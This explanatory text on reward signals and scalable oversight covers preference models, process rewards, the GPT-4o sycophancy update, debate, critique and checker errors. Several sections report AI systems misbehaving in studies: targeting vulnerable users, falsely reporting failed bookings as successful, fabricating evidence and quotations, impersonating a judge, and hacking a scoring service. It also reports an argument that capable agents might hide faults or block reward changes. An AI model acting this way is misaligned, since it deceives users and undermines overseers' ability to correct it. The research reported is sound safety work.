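Experts can notice faults that tests and judges miss, and developers can help them assess work that is too long or difficult to judge alone. But experts normally rate a proposal before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this limits how good the agent can become, since training cannot reinforce a strategy that the rater fails to recognise as good.

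### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Raters find it easier to choose between two answers than to give each a consistent mark. The choices typically come from crowd workers, as *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes. The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

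P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.7, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −ln P for each choice, where P is the predicted probability of that choice. This loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B, in which case the update narrows the gap between the scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) fits its reward by the same principle, but uses the broader family of random utility models, which treat each choice as the result of a fixed value plus random noise.

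That assumption discards information when raters really disagree. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 30 a gentle one. The best-fitting gap in scores is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, whether all 100 raters lean mildly towards bluntness or 70 always want bluntness and 30 always want gentleness. If there are two groups, the agent should find out which one the user belongs to, but a policy trained on this score learns to be blunt with everyone. The score also hides why the minority chose differently. For example, those 30 may have been the only raters who noticed a factual error.

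When raters disagree, fitting a single score to each answer can lose their preferences entirely. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50 percent chance that a rater will prefer either answer in a pair.

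The scores also depend on whom the developers asked and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three public datasets, using an AI grader that matched human labels about 92 percent of the time. They measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points where crowd workers played the user, 8.6 where real users voted on an open website, and 1.5 where annotators came from five countries in a project on diverse values. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was +23.4 points on the open website and −2.3 in the five-country project. A reward model trained on the website's votes would therefore learn to favor responses that endorse many claims they should challenge. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the choice of raters may not explain the whole difference.

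### Scoring the result or each step

An outcome reward gives an agent nothing for merely appearing to make progress, but it spreads the same credit over every action in a successful episode. Step-level scores try to divide that credit. One method estimates the chance of eventual success, V, before and after each step, and scores the step by the change. Here is how this might look for a bug repair that the policy completes in 25 percent of attempts:

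| Step | V before | V after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the failing test | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| Edits an unrelated file | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Finds the faulty line | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Repairs it, and the tests pass | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.30 |

The scores add up to 0.75, the final reward of 1 minus the initial chance of 0.25. The detour now gets a negative score even though the episode succeeded, and a useful search in a failed episode could get a positive one. An agent can't accumulate reward by going back and forth, because the gains and losses cancel. If CoastRunners had scored progress around the course this way, the boat would have gained no reward by circling in the lagoon.

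The difficulty is estimating V. Developers can restart an episode many times from the same point and count the successes, which bases the estimate on the final checker's results but requires much more computation. They also cannot restart once a step has changed something outside the environment, for example by sending an email. A *process reward model*, which is a reward model trained to score individual steps, requires less computation.

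A process reward model learns whatever distinguishes good steps from bad ones in its training data. In written reasoning, good steps often share tidy notation, an explicit justification and a confident transition to the next line. A policy can copy these features more easily than it can make a valid inference. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that trained a policy with GRPO against such a model. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43 percent of the gain in reward, which means that much of the gain had come from the wording.

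Adding up raw step scores, rather than the change in V at each step, creates a further incentive to write more steps. A reliable check of the final result corrects the total reward but not how it is divided among the steps. If an empty but plausible step raises V from 0.3 to 0.7, that step gets +0.4, and later steps are penalized when V falls again.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, one of its main ChatGPT models, shows that making user approval part of the reward can make a model markedly more sycophantic. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

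The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can have this effect without making the old one any less accurate. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted user approval is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If approval is added with weight w, the flattering answer comes out ahead as soon as 0.4w exceeds 0.2, that is, when w is above 0.5. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights. It also published no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so how much of the change this signal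 caused is uncertain.)

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update, but OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings among their metrics, so this test partly measured the same approval that training had increased and was unlikely to reveal the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

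By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it wanted. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

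### Training on users' reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart, which happens to about 0.1 percent of messages. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained on this signal, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. The researchers then trained three policies that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each live on at least a million prompts from real users.

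| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart when a conversation is ending, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. With the highest weight, the policy sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished. This problem could not be predicted from the high correlation measured beforehand, because none of the ten versions had an incentive to produce farewells for their own sake. The gain was also small in absolute terms, about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that training raised hearts by up to 28 percent while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent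 drop in the helpfulness score.

Users differ in how easily a model can win their approval by harmful means. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked about problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and only 2 percent of them gave good ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours such targeting because treating the two groups differently earns the highest total reward. Paid annotators are harder to target, since the model usually has no information about who will rate it and can learn only tricks that work on average.

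In the flight-booking case, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the trained model began to talk users out of travelling instead. Mixing in safety data helped little in the setting with vulnerable users, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the starting model and the one that targeted 2 percent of users. Other language models played the users and supplied their ratings, so the results show that models can learn to find and exploit such users, but they don't measure how common those users are.

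Sycophancy has causes other than approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After imitation training, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models learned from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so the finding does not rule out live user approval as a cause. It does suggest that removing thumbs ratings would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

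### Waiting for a measured outcome

Delay is a problem for OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour and used its predictions to choose among candidate replies. They continued 1,500 real conversations with a simulated user in place of the real one, and another model estimated whether the user would come back.

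Choosing replies by predicted return alone improved this estimate less than half as much as using a weighted mixture of 26 signals. The candidate replies' scores for predicted return were almost equal because a single reply has so little effect on whether someone returns days later. Choosing replies only to make the user agree achieved 95 percent of the mixture's gain. Under policies that selected for agreement and similar signals, users also wrote shorter messages with fewer signs of distress. A developer who tracked only retention and expressed distress would have seen both improve, but Zhu and colleagues attribute the change in messages to users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

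Zhu and colleagues report that a version trained on the mixture improved user retention in a live test. Retention is also in the company's commercial interest, and the researchers could not measure at that scale whether users' symptoms improved.

### The dispute over learning from experience

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from *grounded* rewards, signals that come from the environment after the agent acts. Exam results could reward a language tutor, and measured tensile strength could reward a search for new materials. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good rather than whether the recipe looked promising. Silver and Sutton's main example of what learning from grounded rewards makes possible is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with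 a proof checker.

For open-ended goals, Silver and Sutton propose a learned reward function that selects and combines measurements to suit the request. For "Improve my fitness", the reward might be a function of heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust the function over time, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a lot of learning. In their view, every reward is an approximation, and one that people can revise after seeing its consequences is better than one based on how an answer looks beforehand. They compare this to how people change the goals they set for one another when they notice someone gaming those goals, and they acknowledge that the approach offers no guarantees.

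Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that experience is likely to produce far more capable agents, but objects that nobody has described a reward that stays safe when such an agent maximises it. An agent that maximises fitness readings has a reason to force its user to exercise, and one that maximises reported satisfaction has a reason to manipulate the reports. If every available combination of measurements can be maximised in some harmful way, a flexible method of choosing among them does not help.

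Byrnes accepts that developers can repair today's agents by changing the reward when they notice a fault. But an agent that plans well enough would treat this repair as an obstacle, and might hide the fault or prevent the change. If so, a long record of successful repairs on weaker agents is poor evidence that stronger ones can be repaired. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger, but would give up the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, but that no one has found it.

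The simulated bookings support part of each argument. Checking the airline's records would have removed the reward for lying, as Silver and Sutton would expect. But they also propose using people's satisfaction to correct a bad reward, and even a fairly small model learned to influence those people.

Good results from current agents can't show which side is right, because both sides expect them. A better test would give agents of increasing ability a grounded reward with a known fault and let user feedback revise it. The experimenters would keep a separate measure of the user's real interests, which neither the agent nor the reward function could access. If Silver and Sutton are right, the revisions will bring the reward into agreement with this measure, even for the most capable agents. If Byrnes is right, then beyond some level of ability, reported satisfaction will keep rising while the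 separate measure falls, or the agent will interfere with the revisions. A failure would be strong evidence against the proposal, but a success would be weaker evidence for it, because Byrnes's concern is about agents more capable than any in the test.

Until someone runs such a test, grounded rewards are safest where the agent cannot alter the measurement or influence the person who would correct it, and where mistakes are reversible.

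### Sources by type of task

In this table, the independent check stays out of the reward, so that training does not teach the agent to satisfy it.

| Task | Main source of reward | Independent check | Watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a clear specification | Tests the agent cannot read or edit | Experts read a sample of the changes | Hard-coded outputs |
| Questions with known answers | Answer checker | Review of the reasoning and of rejected answers | Lucky guesses, unusual formats |
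| Bookings, refunds and other transactions | The record in the receiving system | Tool logs compared with what the agent told the user | False reports of success, talking users out of the request |
| Research briefings | AI judge with a rubric and reference answer, plus programs that check the figures | Experts check a sample against the sources | Padding, persuasive errors |
| Style and tone | Reward model trained on comparisons | Tests of accuracy and sycophancy | Length, flattery |
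| Personal or medical advice | Expert raters with written guidelines | Follow-up on users' welfare, with results for vulnerable groups reported separately | Agreement, targeting of vulnerable users |
| Long-term goals such as learning a language | Frequent signals that predict the outcome | The delayed outcome itself, such as an exam | Rising engagement without progress |

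## Judging work the judge could not do alone

A rater who can check an answer rewards the agent for being right, but one who lacks the time or knowledge has to go by appearances, such as whether the argument is coherent and whether it cites figures. These features often accompany good work, so the ratings can look reasonable before training begins. But if the policy can more easily produce a wrong answer that looks right than find the right one, training on these ratings will teach it to produce convincing wrong answers.

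### Raters with three minutes to read

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a policy against a reward model fitted to human ratings. The study compared whether outputs were correct with whether raters with limited time judged them correct, before and after training.

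In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 raters could read the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The policies had 7 billion parameters. For questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated human raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

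| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval by raters | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. Less effort by the raters does not explain the result, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test a rater wrote. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled raters far less often.

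The question-answering half has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that training had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage. When they used a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full passages, and had it write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy under the general reward model rose from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

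*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that hurried raters can't check long passages either, and that many companies train on shortened inputs. The first point is a fair defence of the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the policy should be unable to see the answer. The critique casts less doubt on the programming result. About 30 percent of those prompts were also shortened, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The critics did not repeat the study with human raters.

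Later work found the same pattern without the missing passages, though with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of solutions contained commentary in which the policy impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

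### Splitting the task

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, aims to give the judge better help as tasks get harder. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can evaluate unaided. People then use those assistants to evaluate a harder task. Their verdicts train a reward model, which is used to train an agent that can help people evaluate still harder tasks. For the transport office's briefing, one assistant might compare every figure with its source while another recalculates the change in injuries. The councillor's adviser would judge those results instead of the whole briefing at once.

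Small errors add up when work is checked in parts. If a briefing rests on 20 claims and each check has an independent 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 checks are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. A round of checking can fail because the check itself lets a false claim through or because the person carries it out incorrectly (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). Some parts will still need judgment, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that splitting the work remains useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

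Sometimes the parts of an answer need different specialists, none of whom can judge the whole. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) measures accuracy using labels that rule out one wrong option without identifying the right one. If a question has K options, each label rules out a wrong one at random, and a model chooses the ruled-out option in a fraction h of cases, then the model's accuracy is 1 − (K − 1)h. With four options and h = 0.1, the accuracy is 70 percent.

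Presenting work in parts is not enough on its own. Kenton and colleagues told their policy to write solutions in short numbered steps, and compared these with ordinary solutions under the same judge. With the numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. A single judge still read the whole solution, so this is a weak test of recursive reward modelling, which would also train assistants to evaluate the steps.

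### Adding a critic

In AI critique, a second model reads the task and the answer and describes any errors, preferably with evidence the judge can test, such as an input that makes a program fail. The judge checks the critique before giving the verdict that becomes the reward.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The baseline was *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its answer and no critic responds. The score was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

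The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairs, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, so further rounds of argument were unnecessary when the aim was only to label existing answers.

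Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairs to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked answers much less often once they had a critic's opinion. This explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs, but a developer can measure both conditions with little effort before relying on a critic.

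### Letting two models argue

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, or one defends a solution and the other attacks it. The judge's verdict rewards one side at the other's expense. The hope is that a false answer has a weak point and that an opponent as able as its defender will find it, so the judge has to assess only that point.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 human judges, using ten scientific and technical topics unfamiliar to most people. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the consultancy baseline, where one model argued for an assigned answer and the judge could question it, accuracy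 did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

The improvement is real, but the final accuracy is still poor, since guessing between two statements gives 50 percent. Accuracy on related questions went from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. Carro and colleagues say this shows that the benefit carried over, but they report a p-value of 1.0 for the change, so it provides no evidence of transfer. With AI judges, the effect of debate depended on the model. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

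A judge's verdicts on existing answers don't show what happens when a policy is trained against that judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one policy as both solver and critic. The solver's reward was the fraction of the judge's eight votes it won, and the critic's was the remaining fraction, apart from penalties for length and format.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
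| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers (the ceiling) | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the ceiling. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining, which matters when there is no answer key for deciding when to stop training. The debate runs used a learning rate one quarter as high, and half of each batch trained the critic, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in hacking. Debate with a frozen outside critic did no better than the judge alone in preliminary runs, which suggests that the critic has to learn along with the solver.

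### Training a strong model on weak labels

The previous methods improve the judge's verdict, whereas weak-to-strong training accepts flawed verdicts and tries to get more out of them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual experiment. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, let it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

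PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling 80, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that copies all of its supervisor's mistakes has a PGR of 0. A student can do better if pretraining has already taught it the relevant distinction and the labels mainly show it which distinction to use. But it may also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes.

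In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which chat response people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel for five days and sharing their findings, reached 0.97. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data.

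The higher number warrants some caution. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring service as often as they liked, and some hacked it, for example by trying random seeds and keeping the lucky ones. When the researchers adapted another of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the 0.5-point gain was within the noise. They suspect they extracted the larger model's own preferences poorly.

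Weak labels can also make a strong model worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found this in 11 of 19 tests in which the supervisor labeled images corrupted in a way it had not seen in training. Supervising an agent on tasks beyond the supervisor's experience involves the same kind of shift.

### Is checking easier than doing?

All four methods rely on the assumption that judging work is easier than producing it. Even weak-to-strong training needs a supervisor that judges better than chance on tasks it can't do well itself. The assumption holds better for some kinds of work than for others.

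Mathematical proofs are the best case. A program can check every step of a formal proof, so people only need to confirm that the translation into formal terms is correct. A judge can reject an ordinary written proof if a critic points to one broken step. Judging only the final answer to a problem is harder. Kenton and colleagues note that a flawed derivation can still end in the right answer, so a judge who finds the flaw may still have to solve the problem themselves.

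With a large code change, confirming a fault is much easier than confirming that none exists. A single failing input proves a bug, but a wrong program could pass all of the three to five tests the raters wrote for it. A critic is therefore most useful when it finds a failing input that the judge only has to run. Someone who understands the system still has to check the requirements that nobody turned into tests.

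A judge can check only part of a research report. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in papers and asked AI reviewers to find them. The best model caught 71.6 percent, and all the models together caught 83.3 percent, so about one error in six got past all of them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists credited AI reviewers with finding discrepancies between papers and their code. But experts disagree about how much an experiment should count towards a conclusion, and a judge still has to decide that when the report is split into smaller questions.

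The assumption that checking work is easier than doing it mostly fails for long-term plans. Suppose an agent proposes a five-year plan to reduce road injuries. A judge can check the budget and the legal powers it relies on. But judging whether drivers will adapt to the new limits, or whether the next council will keep them, requires the same forecasting as writing the plan, and the judge might need years of results to settle either question. An assisted judge's verdict on such a plan is better used as advice to the people deciding than as a training reward.

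Easy checking isn't sufficient either. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic's advantage over the judge predicted whether the critic helped, but how much better the critic was at checking than at solving did not.

### Testing the help against experts

Before trusting a method on work that nobody can score, developers can test it where experts know the answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the standard design, called *sandwiching* because the model's ability is meant to lie between that of non-experts and experts. Developers choose such a task and hide the answers from the non-experts. One group of non-experts judges the work alone and another judges it with assistance, and the developers compare both with the experts. The share of the gap that assistance closes is

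(assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

If unaided judges are right 60 percent of the time, assisted judges 72 percent and experts 90 percent, assistance closes 40 percent of the gap between unaided judges and experts (12 of 30 points). The developers should also score the assistant alone. If it does better than the assisted judges, the judges are adding mistakes to its verdicts.

Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most in training. Suppose unaided judges accept 70 percent of correct code changes and 30 percent of wrong ones. With an assistant that explains each change fluently, they accept 95 percent of the correct changes and 50 percent of the wrong ones. If half the changes are correct, the judges' average accuracy rises from 70 to 72.5 percent, even though they accept more wrong changes.

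| 100 code changes | Right verdicts, unaided | Right verdicts, assisted | Wrong changes accepted, unaided | Wrong changes accepted, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 correct, 20 wrong | 70 | 86 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 correct, 80 wrong | 70 | 59 | 24 | 40 |

The assistant appears clearly successful on the easier set, where judges reach 16 more right verdicts, although they also accept four more wrong changes. On the harder set, it lowers overall accuracy. The assistant improves overall accuracy only when more than 44 percent of the changes are correct, and developers want assistance most for tasks on which the agent often fails. Developers therefore have to report validation results separately for correct and wrong work.

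Real raters show this pattern. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, raters who saw an AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Raters given some other forms of help showed no sign of this over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that AI help made testers more accurate overall, but that the AI's false alarms and missed bugs misled them. Also giving testers detailed background knowledge reduced some of that harm. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it difficult to help judges who know that the AI is usually but not always right.

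The test sample should include outputs from a policy already trained against the assisted judges. Wen and colleagues' raters accepted 29.6 percent of the starting model's wrong programs and 47.9 percent of the trained model's, so testing the raters on the starting model alone would have greatly overstated their later reliability. Even a thorough test covers only tasks that experts can judge, so applying its result to harder tasks assumes that the result generalizes.

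### Invented faults, shared blind spots and persuasion

Model critics sometimes invent faults. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people preferred a model's critiques of faulty code to human critiques in 63 percent of cases, although the model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone. Rewarding critics for winning makes the problem worse. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic learned to fabricate quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Instructions to be honest did not prevent this, because the reward overrode them. Letting the solver reply helped, making accuracy with the weakened judge nearly the same as with the standard judge and no reply.

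Requiring critics to supply a quotation that a program can match, or an input that makes the code fail, would stop some of these bluffs before the judge reads them. It would not catch a fault that both critic and judge overlook, and extra AI judges are likely to overlook it too. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, voting weighted by confidence raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no way of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests combining separate labels from people and AI raters, whose strengths may differ, but this helps only with faults that at least one of them can detect.

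Persuasion is the hardest objection to answer, because debate relies on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones. In some of Carro and colleagues' panels of similar judges, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs. The opposite happened in diverse panels. Kenton and colleagues' critic could learn to recognise wrong solutions, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues now think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players.

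Some evidence points the other way. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, it went back to solving the problems during training, probably because this was the easier way to win. But a prompt creates only a mild form of bad intent, and false claims are unusually easy to expose in mathematics. A fluent falsehood in a research briefing may be much harder to refute in 150 words. Without an answer key, the developers would also need experts to check a sample throughout training to find out which side was winning.

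## Measuring a checker's errors before training

Before a training run, developers can test the checker on work whose quality they already know and count its mistakes. The *false-positive rate*, a, is the share of bad attempts that the checker accepts. The *false-negative rate*, b, is the share of good attempts that it rejects. Developers need both rates because overall accuracy can be high even when the checker makes the errors that matter, as with the assisted judges of code changes. For example, if the agent solves a task 5 percent of the time, a checker that rejects every attempt is 95 percent accurate, but the agent learns nothing from it.

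### How much signal survives random errors

Suppose that the errors are purely random, so that every bad attempt has the same chance a of passing and every good attempt has the same chance b of failing. A good attempt then earns 1 − b on average, and a bad one earns a. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the average reward in a large group is

m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

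GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward. On average, this leaves

good attempt: (1 − b) − m = (1 − a − b)(1 − p)

bad attempt: a − m = −(1 − a − b)p

With a faultless checker, the two values would be 1 − p and −p. The constant a has cancelled out, and the rest of the signal has shrunk by the factor

J = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts good and bad work equally often, and negative for one that accepts bad work more often than good. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when errors are random, the sign of J determines whether GRPO makes good attempts more or less common.

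J does not reveal how many of the rewards go to failures. Take a checker with a = 3 percent and b = 10 percent, so that J = 0.87, and give it 1,000 attempts at a hard task and 1,000 at an easier one:

| Agent's true success rate | Good attempts accepted | Bad attempts accepted | Share of rewards that go to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 28.5 | 39% |
| 50% | 450 | 15 | 3% |

If the errors are random, the agent still learns in the right direction on the hard task, since each success has a 90 percent chance of a reward and each failure only 3 percent. But it learns more slowly than one would expect from J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of good attempts exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ, as Rad and colleagues show. On the easier task, this gap is 87 percent of what it would be with a faultless checker, but on the hard task it is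 only 73 percent because the extra false positives increase σ.

If the 3 percent consists of a single trick, such as a hard-coded output that the test suite always passes, the measured values of a and J do not change. But the checker now accepts the trick every time and correct work only 90 percent of the time, so training reinforces each use of the trick more strongly than each correct attempt. The formula assumes that error rates do not vary with the task or the response. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption and notes that phrases that sway an AI judge violate it.

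Even random errors at identical rates can produce different signals. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares two faults, both with a = b = 10 percent and J = 0.8. The first reverses every verdict in 10 percent of groups, which flips the sign of all the advantages in those groups. The second has a 10 percent chance of rejecting all the good attempts in a group and, independently, a 10 percent chance of accepting all the bad ones. In 18 percent of groups, exactly one of these happens, so every attempt gets the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them.

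### What audits find

Programs that compare an answer with a known one mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets, with GPT-4o supplying the true labels. More than 99 percent of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14 percent of correct answers. On the hardest dataset, one checker rejected 22 percent. The checkers typically rejected correct answers because they were written in a different form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". They also rejected correct answers more often as the models writing the answers became stronger.

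The 99 percent figure is *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it does not mean the false-positive rate is 1 percent. If 80 percent of the answers in such a test are correct, 99 percent precision and a 14 percent false-negative rate imply a false-positive rate of about 3.5 percent. On tasks that the agent solves 5 percent of the time, the same checker's precision would be only 57 percent.

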